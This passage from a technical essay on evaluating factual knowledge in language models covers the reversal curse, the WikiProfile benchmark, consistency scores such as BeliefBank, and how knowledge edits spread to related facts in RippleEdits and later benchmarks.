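Models D, E and F have the same pair ratio. Of the three, E gets the most facts right, but its correct answers pair up only as often as chance predicts. F gets the fewest right, and its correct answers are much more closely linked than E's. C's perfect ratio is based on ten pairs.

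When both sides have accuracy p, the excess can't exceed p(1 − p), so a model with 98% accuracy can't have an excess above two points. Dividing the excess by this maximum gives the correlation ρ from the discussion of clusters, which is 1 for C, 0.2 for D, 0 for E and 0.6 for F. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced a closely related score, error consistency, to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to language models and changed it so that two different wrong answers no longer count as agreement.

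Such corrected scores can't replace the other three numbers. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, point out that error consistency is undefined when both accuracies are perfect and zero when only one is perfect. It also can't be high when the two accuracies are far apart, which is likely if one question in a pair is much harder than the other.

Some recent work reports several of these numbers together. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, gives the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts, the average, and the share solved every time. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) gives the shares of question pairs with both answers right, both wrong, and exactly one right. The questions ask who is in front of whom in a line of people, and each pair describes the same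 line in two ways, such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and "Bob is behind Amy".

With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1's average accuracy was 73.1%. It got both versions right in 56.8% of pairs and exactly one right in 32.7%, for a pair ratio of 63%. If the two answers were independent, both would be right in about 53% of pairs, so the observed rate is only three or four points higher. Jiang and Zhai stress that the both-right rate fell much faster than accuracy as the line grew from 4 people, when the both-right rate was 97.0% and accuracy was 98.3%. Squaring the accuracy at each length predicts a fall from 97% to 53%, slightly more than the observed fall. The drop is still just as serious for a user who needs both answers, but it isn't evidence that long lines made the model less consistent than expected from its accuracy.

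That test had only 200 pairs at each length, so an excess of three or four points could be chance. Klein and colleagues recommend resampling, which means drawing as many pairs as the test has, at random and with repeats, recomputing the score, and doing this many times to see how much the score varies. They found that even with 400 trials, the 95% interval for error consistency is about 0.2 wide on a scale from −1 to 1. Model D's excess of 3.8 points has a margin of error of about 1.3 points with 1,000 pairs. With 100 pairs, the margin would be about 4 points, so the excess could be zero.

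## Asking for one fact from both ends

In 2023 GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but it couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. These two questions are a pair like the ones above, except that a single fact answers both. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this kind of failure in *The Reversal Curse* and found a way to produce it experimentally.

### Invented celebrities and real ones

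Berglund and colleagues invented celebrities, who could not have appeared in any model's training data, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about them. For 30 of the celebrities, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description came first. A third group appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases, and the test questions used new wordings.

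| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the opposite order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

On the reversed questions, which gave the description of a film, the model assigned the right director no more probability than a random name from the training set. This held in all 12 training runs, across four sizes of GPT-3. Yet GPT-3 could reverse a fact almost every time when the prompt contained it, so it could make the inference.

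For real people, the testers asked GPT-4 for the mothers and fathers of 1,000 celebrities. It named 79% of these parents, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked it for a child of each parent it had named, and it named the celebrity in 33% of cases. The two figures are often quoted side by side but have different denominators, since the 33% covers only parents GPT-4 had already named. A pair also counted as a success if any of ten answers was right. Of all the individual answers, 28% were right.

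Berglund and colleagues treat this second result as tentative, because they couldn't inspect GPT-4's training text and OpenAI may have trained the model not to reveal information about individuals. The first Llama models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

These results are a problem for precision@1, which usually tests only the object. A test with the relation "mother" or "father" would have credited GPT-4 with 79% of these facts. Requiring the right answer from both ends would have cut that to about 26%, a third of 79%, and the pair ratio could have been no higher than 33%. Which end the test starts from depends on how the database happens to state the relation. Petroni and colleagues suggested using the inverse relation to ask about the subject, but for a left-to-right model that can be a much harder question about the same fact. Testing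 the inverse also isn't always possible, since "___ was born in Florence" has thousands of right answers.

### What the training leaves out

The sentence "A is B" trains a left-to-right model to predict B after A. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains, it does not directly train the model to predict A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that a simplified model trained only on forward facts gives the right answer to a reverse question exactly the same score as every wrong one. This matches the probabilities that Berglund and colleagues measured in GPT-3.

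An early remedy was to train on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reversed the order of the words but kept names intact, so "Ruth Berg was born in Graz" would become "Graz in born was Ruth Berg". This greatly improved answers to reverse questions.

Masked models such as BERT can read a sentence from both sides, but Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that they escape the problem only if training also makes them predict the name that the reverse question asks for. On invented celebrities, BERT-large answered 86.4% of reverse questions correctly. Gemma 3 4B, a left-to-right model, reached 45.0% after training on passages that each followed a partly masked copy of themselves. Both scores fell to 0% when the training never hid the name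 being asked for.

The team then looked for signs that a model which answers from both ends has a single representation of the fact, but found little. The internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart. A simple classifier also couldn't tell whether a step from one fact led to its reverse or to another fact, which was unrelated in Gemma's case and about the same subject in BERT's. This is what one would expect if the models stored each direction separately. But the distances are averages over just 20 facts, and the classifier could detect only linear patterns, as Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge.

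### WikiProfile's ten questions

Training experiments can show that a model fails to learn a reverse link, but not how often this affects real facts in large models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built the WikiProfile benchmark to measure this. Their title refers to two reasons for a wrong answer. The model either never stored the fact (an empty shelf) or stored it but can't retrieve it (a lost key).

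The benchmark has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with ten questions about each. The subject of a fact is the entity the article mentions first, and the object is the one it mentions later. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money.

| Questions | What the model gets | Right answer | Purpose |
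| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completion | The article's text, cut off just before Paterson's name | Bobby Paterson | Encoding |
| Question in context | The same text, with its last sentence turned into a question | Bobby Paterson | Encoding |
| Direct, in two wordings | A question that names the band and asks for the bassist | Bobby Paterson | Knowledge |
| Reverse, in two wordings | A question that names the bassist and asks for the band | Love and Money | Knowledge |
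| Multiple choice, four versions | Each direct and reverse question with four options | As above | Recognition |

Each question needs a single right answer, so some reverse questions include an extra detail. For example, many films have premiered at the Rome Film Festival, so a question about one of them also names its director. The model can then use the added detail as another way to reach the answer.

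A model answers each question eight times. If c answers are correct and i are incorrect, the question's grade is

$$g = \frac{c}{c+i}$$

Partly correct answers and refusals don't count, and the model passes if g is above 0.5. A fact is encoded if the model passes either encoding task. The model knows the fact only if it passes all four knowledge questions. The testers measure knowledge twice, with and without thinking (written reasoning before the answer). They always measure encoding without thinking, since a model could otherwise work out a fact it hadn't stored.

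The results put each fact into one of five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

(A model could also know a fact without thinking and fail both encoding tasks. This happened for fewer than 0.5% of facts, and the testers left those out.)

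Suppose a model gets these invented results on the Love and Money fact:

| Question | Correct without thinking | Correct with thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completion | 3 of 8 | |
| Question in context | 7 of 8 | |
| Direct, close to the article's wording | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Direct, everyday wording | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Reverse, close to the article's wording | 5 of 7 | 7 of 8 |
| Reverse, everyday wording | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

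The model passes the question in context, so the fact is encoded. Without thinking, it fails the last question, so it doesn't know the fact. With thinking, it passes all four, so the profile is "recall with thinking". A P@1 test would probably have used one of the direct questions and marked the fact as right.

### What the models stored and what they could recall

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models and graded more than four million answers. The table gives the percentage of facts in each of the four main profiles for six of the models.

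| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. However, 26% of all the facts for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5 were encoded but not known without thinking. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is now the main obstacle to factual accuracy in the strongest models.

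The definitions account for some of that gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes four out of four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each question and its results were independent, it would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%. In practice, results on the same fact are correlated, so the effect is smaller.

The direct questions alone make a fairer comparison. GPT-5 passed both of them for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so it lost 17% when it no longer had the article's text. It lost about 35% when it also had to pass the reverse questions. Recall is still a weakness on the direct questions alone, but only about half as large as when the reverse questions are included.

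Calderon and colleagues also write that making a model larger doesn't necessarily improve what it can access, but in the Gemma 3 family, larger models were much better at recalling the facts they had encoded. Direct recall rose from about 6% of encoded facts in the smallest model to 47% in the largest. Recall failures also rose, from 13% of all facts to 32%, but the largest model had encoded five times as many facts.

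Facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages were harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of pages and recalled 63.3% of those without thinking. For the most visited fifth, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%. Most of its errors on rare facts were therefore recall failures, but rarity had a larger relative effect on encoding. It made encoding failures 11 times as common and recall failures 2.4 times as common.

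The reverse questions were harder too. GPT-5 passed both wordings for 74% of encoded facts, compared with 82.9% in the direct order. It passed all four questions for about 65%, only slightly more than the 61% expected if success in the two directions were independent, so it could answer roughly 9% of encoded facts only in the reverse direction. The problem is much milder than the total failure in the 2023 experiment, probably because the training text states many real facts in both orders.

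Wording made no significant difference to overall pass rates in any of 104 comparisons, but Faghih and colleagues found that averages can stay steady while the answers to individual questions change.

All the facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training text, so the encoding rates would probably be lower for facts from more obscure sources. The article's text, about 100 words on average, may also help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that seemed hard to guess, but a stronger check would be to run the encoding tasks on facts from after a model's training, which it can only get right by guessing.

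Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and graded the answers, and was also one of the models tested. Bias in the grading is unlikely to matter much, because GPT-5 gave the same grade to 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 answers. The questions also seem sound, because the testers reviewed the 237 facts that had a question that all four strong models they checked got wrong, and removed 43 of those facts.

### Why thinking helps with simple facts

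With thinking, the models built for it could answer all four questions on 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but didn't know without it. For facts they hadn't encoded, the figure was below 20%. Thinking raised GPT-5's score by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which narrowed the gap from nine points to two.

This is surprising, since recalling who played bass in a band doesn't take several steps. If thinking only made the answers more varied, one of the eight would be more likely to be right, but getting nearly all eight right would be harder. The thinking models got nearly all eight right more often with thinking than without, so variety probably doesn't fully explain their improvement. Gemma 3 models with 4 billion or more parameters, which were only told to reason step by step, became less consistent, so they may have benefited only from variety.

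In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested why reasoning helps Gemini 2.5 Flash answer simple questions by replacing its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a second set of simple questions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so extra computation accounts for part of the benefit, as it probably did when Greenblatt added numbers to prompts. But on SimpleQA Verified, filler longer than about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

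The content of the reasoning also mattered. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had recalled while reasoning and deleted any statement that gave away the answer. Putting the remaining facts in the prompt, with reasoning turned off, recovered most of the gain in the share of questions the model answered correctly at least once in many attempts. Related facts apparently make the wanted one easier to retrieve, much as thinking about a band's early years might bring back the name of its bassist. However, the model may invent some of these facts. The researchers checked them with a search engine and found that reasoning with false intermediate facts led to wrong final answers substantially more often.

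*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step, and concluded that they don't reason as well as they can by default when recalling facts. Reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, improved their recall.

### A missing link or one out of reach

A model that fails a reverse question may have learned only the link from the band to the bassist, or it may also have the reverse link but be unable to use it when the question comes without answer options. Calderon and colleagues favour the second explanation, mainly because of their multiple-choice results. With four options to choose from, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. The researchers argue that models without the reverse link should have struggled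 in this format too.

But a model can answer a reverse multiple-choice question with the forward link alone. If asked which of four bands Bobby Paterson formed, it can recall each band's bassist and pick the band that matches Paterson. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found good evidence that models do something like this. They trained six chat models on invented celebrities like those in the 2023 experiment, then gave the models a description and asked for the name.

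| Order in training | Correct in free answers | Correct with four options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name first | 0.3–3.9% | 65–78% |
| Description first | 85–94% | 22–31% |

The second row is stranger, because these models could produce the name unaided but did about as well as chance (25%) when they had to pick it from a list. Both rows make sense if a model starts from the names in the options and tries to recall what it knows about each, which works after name-first training but not after description-first training. When Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the name-first models began with a name in 82% to 97% of these questions.

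Success in multiple choice therefore shows that a model has stored some connection between the band and the bassist, but not that the connection runs in both directions. A correct answer after reasoning doesn't show this either. Gekhman and colleagues noticed that models often list candidate answers while they reason, and a model that lists four bands and checks each one has in effect turned the question into multiple choice.

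The definition of encoding has a similar problem. Both encoding tasks require the model to produce the object, so they test only the forward direction. Calling a reverse failure a "recall failure" assumes that the model stores the fact as one item it can retrieve from either end, which is the point in dispute. This assumption matters less for failures on direct questions, because there the model has just produced the same answer in a richer context, and this may also explain some of the hidden knowledge that probes detect.

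The missing-link reading has strong support when the training text contains only one order, as in the experiments by Berglund and colleagues and by Coda-Forno and colleagues. Nobody outside the companies can check which orders the training text for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 contained, and both kinds of failure probably occur in these models. An open model with searchable training text would allow a better test. Berglund and colleagues suggested searching such text for facts stated in only one order. If reverse failures were largely limited to those facts, missing links would be the more likely cause.

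### Training models on the relations themselves

A third possible cause of a reverse failure is that the model doesn't understand the relation. For example, it may not have learned that if A is the father of B, then B is A's child. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated this from the effect of word order. They trained small models like GPT-2 from scratch on text about invented people, with relations such as father and son, friend, and spouse. For most people the text stated each relation from both sides, but for a test group it gave only one side, such as "A is the father of B".

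Two questions about that sentence separate the effect of inference from the effect of word order. "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation, which the text never states for these people, but it keeps A before B. "Who is the father of B?" requires no inference, but it reverses the order. With 2,000 groups of people in the training text, the models reached more than 95% on the first kind of question and only about 50% on the second. Symmetric relations showed the same gap, even though "A is a friend of B" means the same in reverse. When the text stated people's jobs in both orders, the gap nearly disappeared. Word order was therefore the main obstacle for these models.

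Zhu and colleagues also tested when the models learn the rule well enough to apply it to new people. The prompt stated a relation between two such people, and the model had to complete the inverse or symmetric statement. Accuracy stayed near zero with up to 2,000 training groups and then rose steeply. With 10,000 groups and ten varied versions of each group's facts, it was 95% for inverse relations and 97% for symmetric ones. With only one version, it was 13.5% and 18.7%. Accuracy rose similarly for a GPT-2 model already trained on ordinary text, from below 40% with 30,000 groups to about 99% with 50,000.

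These scores may overstate what the models learned. The prompt mentions only two people, so a model that always completes the sentence with the other name gets full marks regardless of the relation. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of shallow matching could solve some items. Prompts with a third person, or with relations that don't reverse, would be a harder test.

Learning the rule also didn't guarantee recall. As the number of groups grew to 200,000, accuracy on the inferred facts about people in the training text fell below 5%, while accuracy on new people stayed high. Adding layers restored much of the lost accuracy, so the model of fixed size probably had too many names to memorize.

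In *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives*, Yuan and Vlachos (2025) trained language models directly for symmetry. Their test gives the model a statement, swaps the subject and object, and asks whether the second statement follows from the first or contradicts it. If a station is part of a rail network, for example, the network can't be part of the station. RoBERTa-large scored 48.3%, slightly below chance. After training on between 48 and 400 examples, depending on the method, it scored 100%, even when codes replaced all the names.

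The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because a model only has to learn which of the 14 relations in the data are symmetric. The training also lowered performance on a general test of inference by between 5.8% and 21.5%. The test always supplies the first statement, so it measures whether a model can apply a rule, not whether it can recall the fact from either end.

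## Testing whether answers obey the rules that link facts

A tester can also apply rules such as symmetry to what a model recalls, without supplying any statement in the prompt. The tester can ask many questions and look for answers that can't all be true, which doesn't require an answer key. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, a 2025 survey by Cheng, Li and colleagues, gives two examples. Macaw, a question-answering model from 2021, answers "yes" to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?" but "no" to "Does a magpie have wings?" Llama 2 70B accepted both that an albatross is an organism and that it isn't.

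Another way is to change one fact in the model and ask about the facts that depend on it.

### Counting broken rules

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) scored a model based on contradictions among its answers. They asked Macaw yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants and checked the answers against 2,612 rules. Of these, 1,836 are implications, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail". The other 776 are exclusions, such as "if X is a dog, then X is not a bird".

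A rule applies to a subject only if the model accepts the rule's premise. The measure of inconsistency is the share of applicable rules whose conclusion the model rejects:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{premise accepted and conclusion rejected}}{\text{premise accepted}}$$

Consistency is 1 − τ. Here is the dog rule with invented answers about five subjects:

| Subject | "Is it a dog?" | "Does it have a tail?" | Result |
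| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poodle | yes | yes | Rule kept |
| Beagle | yes | no | Rule broken |
| Sunflower | yes | yes | Rule kept |
| Swallow | no | yes | Rule doesn't apply |
| Trout | no | no | Rule doesn't apply |

The rule applies to three subjects and the model breaks it once, so τ is 1/3 and consistency is 67%. The sunflower counts as a success because a model that labels it a dog should also label it as having a tail. The composition score from 2023 is similar but counts a case only if the premises are right, so unlike consistency, it needs an answer key.

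Macaw's consistency was 72.5%, only slightly above the 70.3% (1,836/2,612) that a model answering "yes" to everything would score if every rule came up equally often. Such a model would keep all the implications and break all the exclusions. Macaw also leaned toward "yes". It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but it also accepted many false ones, such as "A poodle is a bathroom", so only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true.

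Kassner and colleagues then used the rules to correct Macaw's answers. A program weighed the model's confidence in each answer against a penalty for each broken rule, and reversed the answers that conflicted most with the others. For example, Macaw had answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the program rejected "vertebrate". In a separate experiment without these corrections, they gave Macaw three of its earlier answers about the same subject before each new question.

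| Method | Accuracy (F-score) | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Reminders chosen at random | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Reminders chosen for relevance | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Program that corrects answers | 85.8 | 96.0 |

Random reminders made the answers considerably more accurate but not more consistent. The gain from the correcting program wasn't due to consistency alone. People had selected and checked the implications, so these rules added knowledge that the model may have lacked, and the exclusions were bound to help a model that said "yes" too often.

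The program also made mistakes. Macaw had correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it had also answered that rats have tails and catch mice. Several weak rules together outweighed the correct answer, so the program changed it to "a rat is a cat". This change made the answers more consistent with the rules but added a false one.

### Finding the fewest answers to change

Rules about order allow a more thorough check, because a single contradiction can run through many answers. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked models to compare every pair in a set of people, artworks or places. Their score works like this:

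1. Ask about each pair twice, once in each order, such as "Was Nora born before or after Paul?" and "Was Paul born before or after Nora?"
2. Draw an arrow for each answer, from the earlier person to the later one.
3. Find the smallest number of arrows to reverse so that everyone fits into a single order.
4. Divide this number by the number of pairs, N(N−1)/2.

Suppose a model gives these answers about four people:

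| Pair | Born first, by the first answer | Born first, by the second answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth and Nora | Ruth | Ruth |
| Ruth and Emil | Ruth | Ruth |
| Ruth and Paul | Ruth | Ruth |
| Nora and Emil | Nora | Nora |
| Emil and Paul | Emil | Emil |
| Nora and Paul | Paul | Nora |

Only the last pair is inconsistent. Changing "Paul" to "Nora" there would make all 12 answers fit the order Ruth, Nora, Emil, Paul. One change for six pairs gives an inconsistency of 1/6, or about 17%.

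If the model had answered "Paul" both times, no pair would contradict itself, but the answers would form a circle, with Nora before Emil, Emil before Paul, and Paul before Nora. Breaking the circle would take two changes, because the model gave each answer twice, so the inconsistency would be 33%. Tests that reword the questions would miss this contradiction, because the model would answer each question the same way every time.

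The score can also set a lower limit on the number of wrong answers without an answer key. The true order contains no contradictions, so if removing every contradiction from a model's answers takes at least two changes, at least two answers must be wrong. But finding the exact minimum number of changes can take far too long for large sets, so Lin and colleagues used an approximation. It can overstate the minimum, so the guarantee no longer holds. A second method gave very similar scores overall, with a correlation of 0.98, but it scored one weak model at 112% on one set, even though the true minimum can't exceed 100%.

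For comparison, a model that always answered "before" would contradict itself on every pair and score 100%. One that answered at random would contradict itself on half the pairs, so its average would be at least 50%.

The next table gives the inconsistency of six models in percent, so lower is better. The people, artworks and US cities come in sets of 20.

| Model | Artworks | Older historical figures | Recent figures | Cities, east–west | Cities, north–south | Family tree |
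| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 13.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 9.8 |
| o4-mini | 14.7 | 14.7 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2 | 57.1 | 63.0 | 74.8 | 75.1 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.9 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 82.2 | 25.5 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.7 | 61.1 | 49.6 | 62.6 | 43.5 | 57.8 |

In the family tree test, the prompt gave ten facts about 11 people, such as "A is the daughter of F", and the model had to work out the other relationships. These facts determine every answer, so the score in the family tree column is the error rate. o4-mini's 1.96% fits two wrong answers out of 102. These errors contradict the prompt, but they don't show whether the model's answers contradict one another.

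The three strongest models in the table gave contradictory answers far more often about older figures, such as the medieval poet Hugh Primas, than about people like Steve Jobs. A model that hasn't learned when two people were born has to guess, and its guesses may vary. Many of these contradictions may therefore come from missing facts rather than from mishandling "before" and "after".

A model can get a perfect score even if the facts it gives are all wrong. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model that places every country at the North Pole and gives each an area of one square metre. Their results suggest a more realistic case, since many models made mistakes when comparing negative longitudes, such as −82 and −91. If a model always made this mistake, its answers would contain no contradictions, but it would reverse east and west across the United States and put Los Angeles in the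 east.

Learning the facts does not guarantee consistent comparisons either. When the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the dates and coordinates themselves, its accuracy on the positions of US states rose from 27% to 96%, but its inconsistency about which of two states lay further east or north stayed at about 33%. For Qwen2-7B, accuracy rose from 35% to 61% and inconsistency rose by 13 points. Only the changes in inconsistency are informative, because the starting levels differ from those in the main experiment.

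### Six questions about Prince's new brother

A model whose answers don't contradict each other may still have memorized each fact separately. To test whether one answer depends on another, researchers change one fact and see which other answers change. They use knowledge editing, a group of methods that replace a single fact, usually by altering some of the model's parameters.

Earlier tests of editing mostly checked whether the model gave the new answer, including when the question was reworded, and whether unrelated facts stayed the same. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) added tests of facts related to the edited one. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, has six criteria. One example edit gives the musician Prince an additional sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

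| Criterion | Question after the edit | Expected answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Composition I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Composition II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Aliases | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
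| Preservation | Who is a sibling of Prince, other than Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Unrelated relations | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

The first four questions should get a new or additional answer, and the last two should not. The first kind of composition goes from Prince to his new sibling and then to a fact about that sibling, while the second goes from the record label to Prince and then to the sibling.

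A model that never learned Carminowe's profession can't name it. Cohen and colleagues therefore used only edits that had worked, and only test questions whose underlying facts the model knew before the edit. For GPT-2 and recently added facts, this left 29% of the questions.

They tested three editing methods, called MEND, ROME and MEMIT. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting, but most other scores were much lower. These are the results for GPT-2, in percent, averaged over recent facts, random facts and facts about popular subjects:

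| Criterion | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical generalization | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Composition I | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Composition II | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Unrelated relations | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The result in the last row is as bad as the others, although the model only had to repeat an answer it had already given. The edits therefore failed to update many facts that should have changed, and they also changed many that should have stayed the same.

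Some of the expected answers are open to dispute. When an edit makes Prince and Carminowe brothers, the paper's illustration expects Prince's mother to stay the same. But one of the rules it describes gives a person the same mother as their sibling, which would replace Prince's mother with Carminowe's. They could also be half-brothers. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with fathers. A new sibling relation could mean that either person's father has changed, and the edit alone doesn't determine which.

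Dong and colleagues also object that some questions depend on Wikidata facts that the model may not have learned. Suppose an edit changes which university someone attended, and the model is then asked which city that person studied in. If the model had learned a different location for the university than the one in Wikidata, its answer will be marked wrong even if it correctly combined the new fact with what it had learned. The filter that Cohen and colleagues used should remove many such cases, but only if later researchers apply it too.

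Other tests from 2023 each cover one kind of consequence. MQuAKE, by Zhong and colleagues, contains questions that take several steps to answer, at least one of which relies on an edited fact. Onoe and colleagues tested whether models can draw conclusions about entities too new to appear in their training text.

### Newer methods on the same questions

Editing methods have improved since 2023, though more on the edited facts than on their consequences. In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) compared their method with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a newer method that protects facts the model has already stored by restricting each change. They made 100 single edits from the part of RippleEdits that covers popular subjects.

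| Criterion | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical generalization | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Composition I | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Composition II | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Aliases | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Preservation | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated relations | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

AlphaEdit got every alias question right, so the new fact was not tied to one name. It correctly answered about half of the questions that went a step beyond the new fact, but only about a fifth of those that required a logical consequence, such as the reverse of a sibling relation. Using ROME on GPT-J, a model from 2021, Cohen and colleagues measured logical generalization scores of 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because popular subjects have more related facts to update.

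Several of these figures may be unreliable. Park and colleagues don't name the model for this test, although the analyses in their main text use Llama 3 8B. All three methods scored zero on the second kind of composition, which may reflect a problem with the questions or the scoring, since ROME and MEMIT reached almost 40% there on the much weaker GPT-2. MEMIT's results for aliases also look too low, since it scored 75.7% on aliases with Llama 3 8B in *ChainEdit*, though its 18.6% on logical generalization in that paper is close to the 0.19 here. With only 100 edits, SUIT's lead over AlphaEdit on logical generalization could easily be due to chance.

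*UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the same pattern in a much larger test, with 311,000 edits built from Wikidata across 25 fields of knowledge. A single question about a related fact may combine several steps, an alias and a reversed relation. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent. The last column is the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same.

| Method | Edited facts | Related facts | Unrelated facts |
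| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 43.7 | 51.8 | 100.0 |
| ROME | 75.8 | 51.4 | 95.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 84.1 | 55.1 | 98.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 69.0 | 93.5 |
| New fact in the prompt, with solved examples | 93.5 | 89.5 | 80.8 |

The first row shows the unedited model's scores, the baseline for the other rows. The unedited model scored 51.8% on related facts, and AlphaEdit scored 55.1%. Its edits therefore raised accuracy on related facts by about three points, compared with 40 points on the edited facts.

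### Weak edits or unconnected facts?

The failed edits behind these scores have at least two possible explanations. The model may store its facts as a list, with no connections between them, or the editing method may have taught it a new reply to one question without properly changing the fact behind it. The first would be a serious failure under the strict definition of knowing, which requires a model to accept everything that follows from a fact.

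The kinds of mistakes models make after an edit favour the second explanation, at least in part. If the related facts had no connection to the edited one, the model should keep giving its old answers. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and the model gave its old answer in only 20.5% of them. In 45% it gave no real answer, with replies like "unknown", and in 34.5% it gave a wrong object or unrelated text. The edits had evidently changed most of the related answers without making them correct.

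Cohen and colleagues also tested putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that" and before the question, instead of editing the model. On popular subjects, LLaMA scored 57.2% on logical generalization with this method, compared with 22.0% with ROME. Averaged over all the criteria and types of fact, the prompt method scored 29 points higher than ROME. The same model could therefore draw many of the consequences of a new fact when the fact was in its prompt.

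*UNIEDIT* reports an even larger gap on related facts, where the prompt method scored 89.5% and AlphaEdit scored 55.1%. Part of the gap may come from the solved examples, which show the model what kind of answer to give, as they did in the tests of rewordings. The prompt method also changed almost a fifth of the unrelated answers, so it sometimes applied the new fact where it didn't belong.

The best separation of method and model comes from Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*. Their benchmark, TRACK, has 500 questions each on Wikidata facts, programming and mathematics. A typical Wikidata question asks where the spouse of the current UK prime minister was born. The procedure has two stages:

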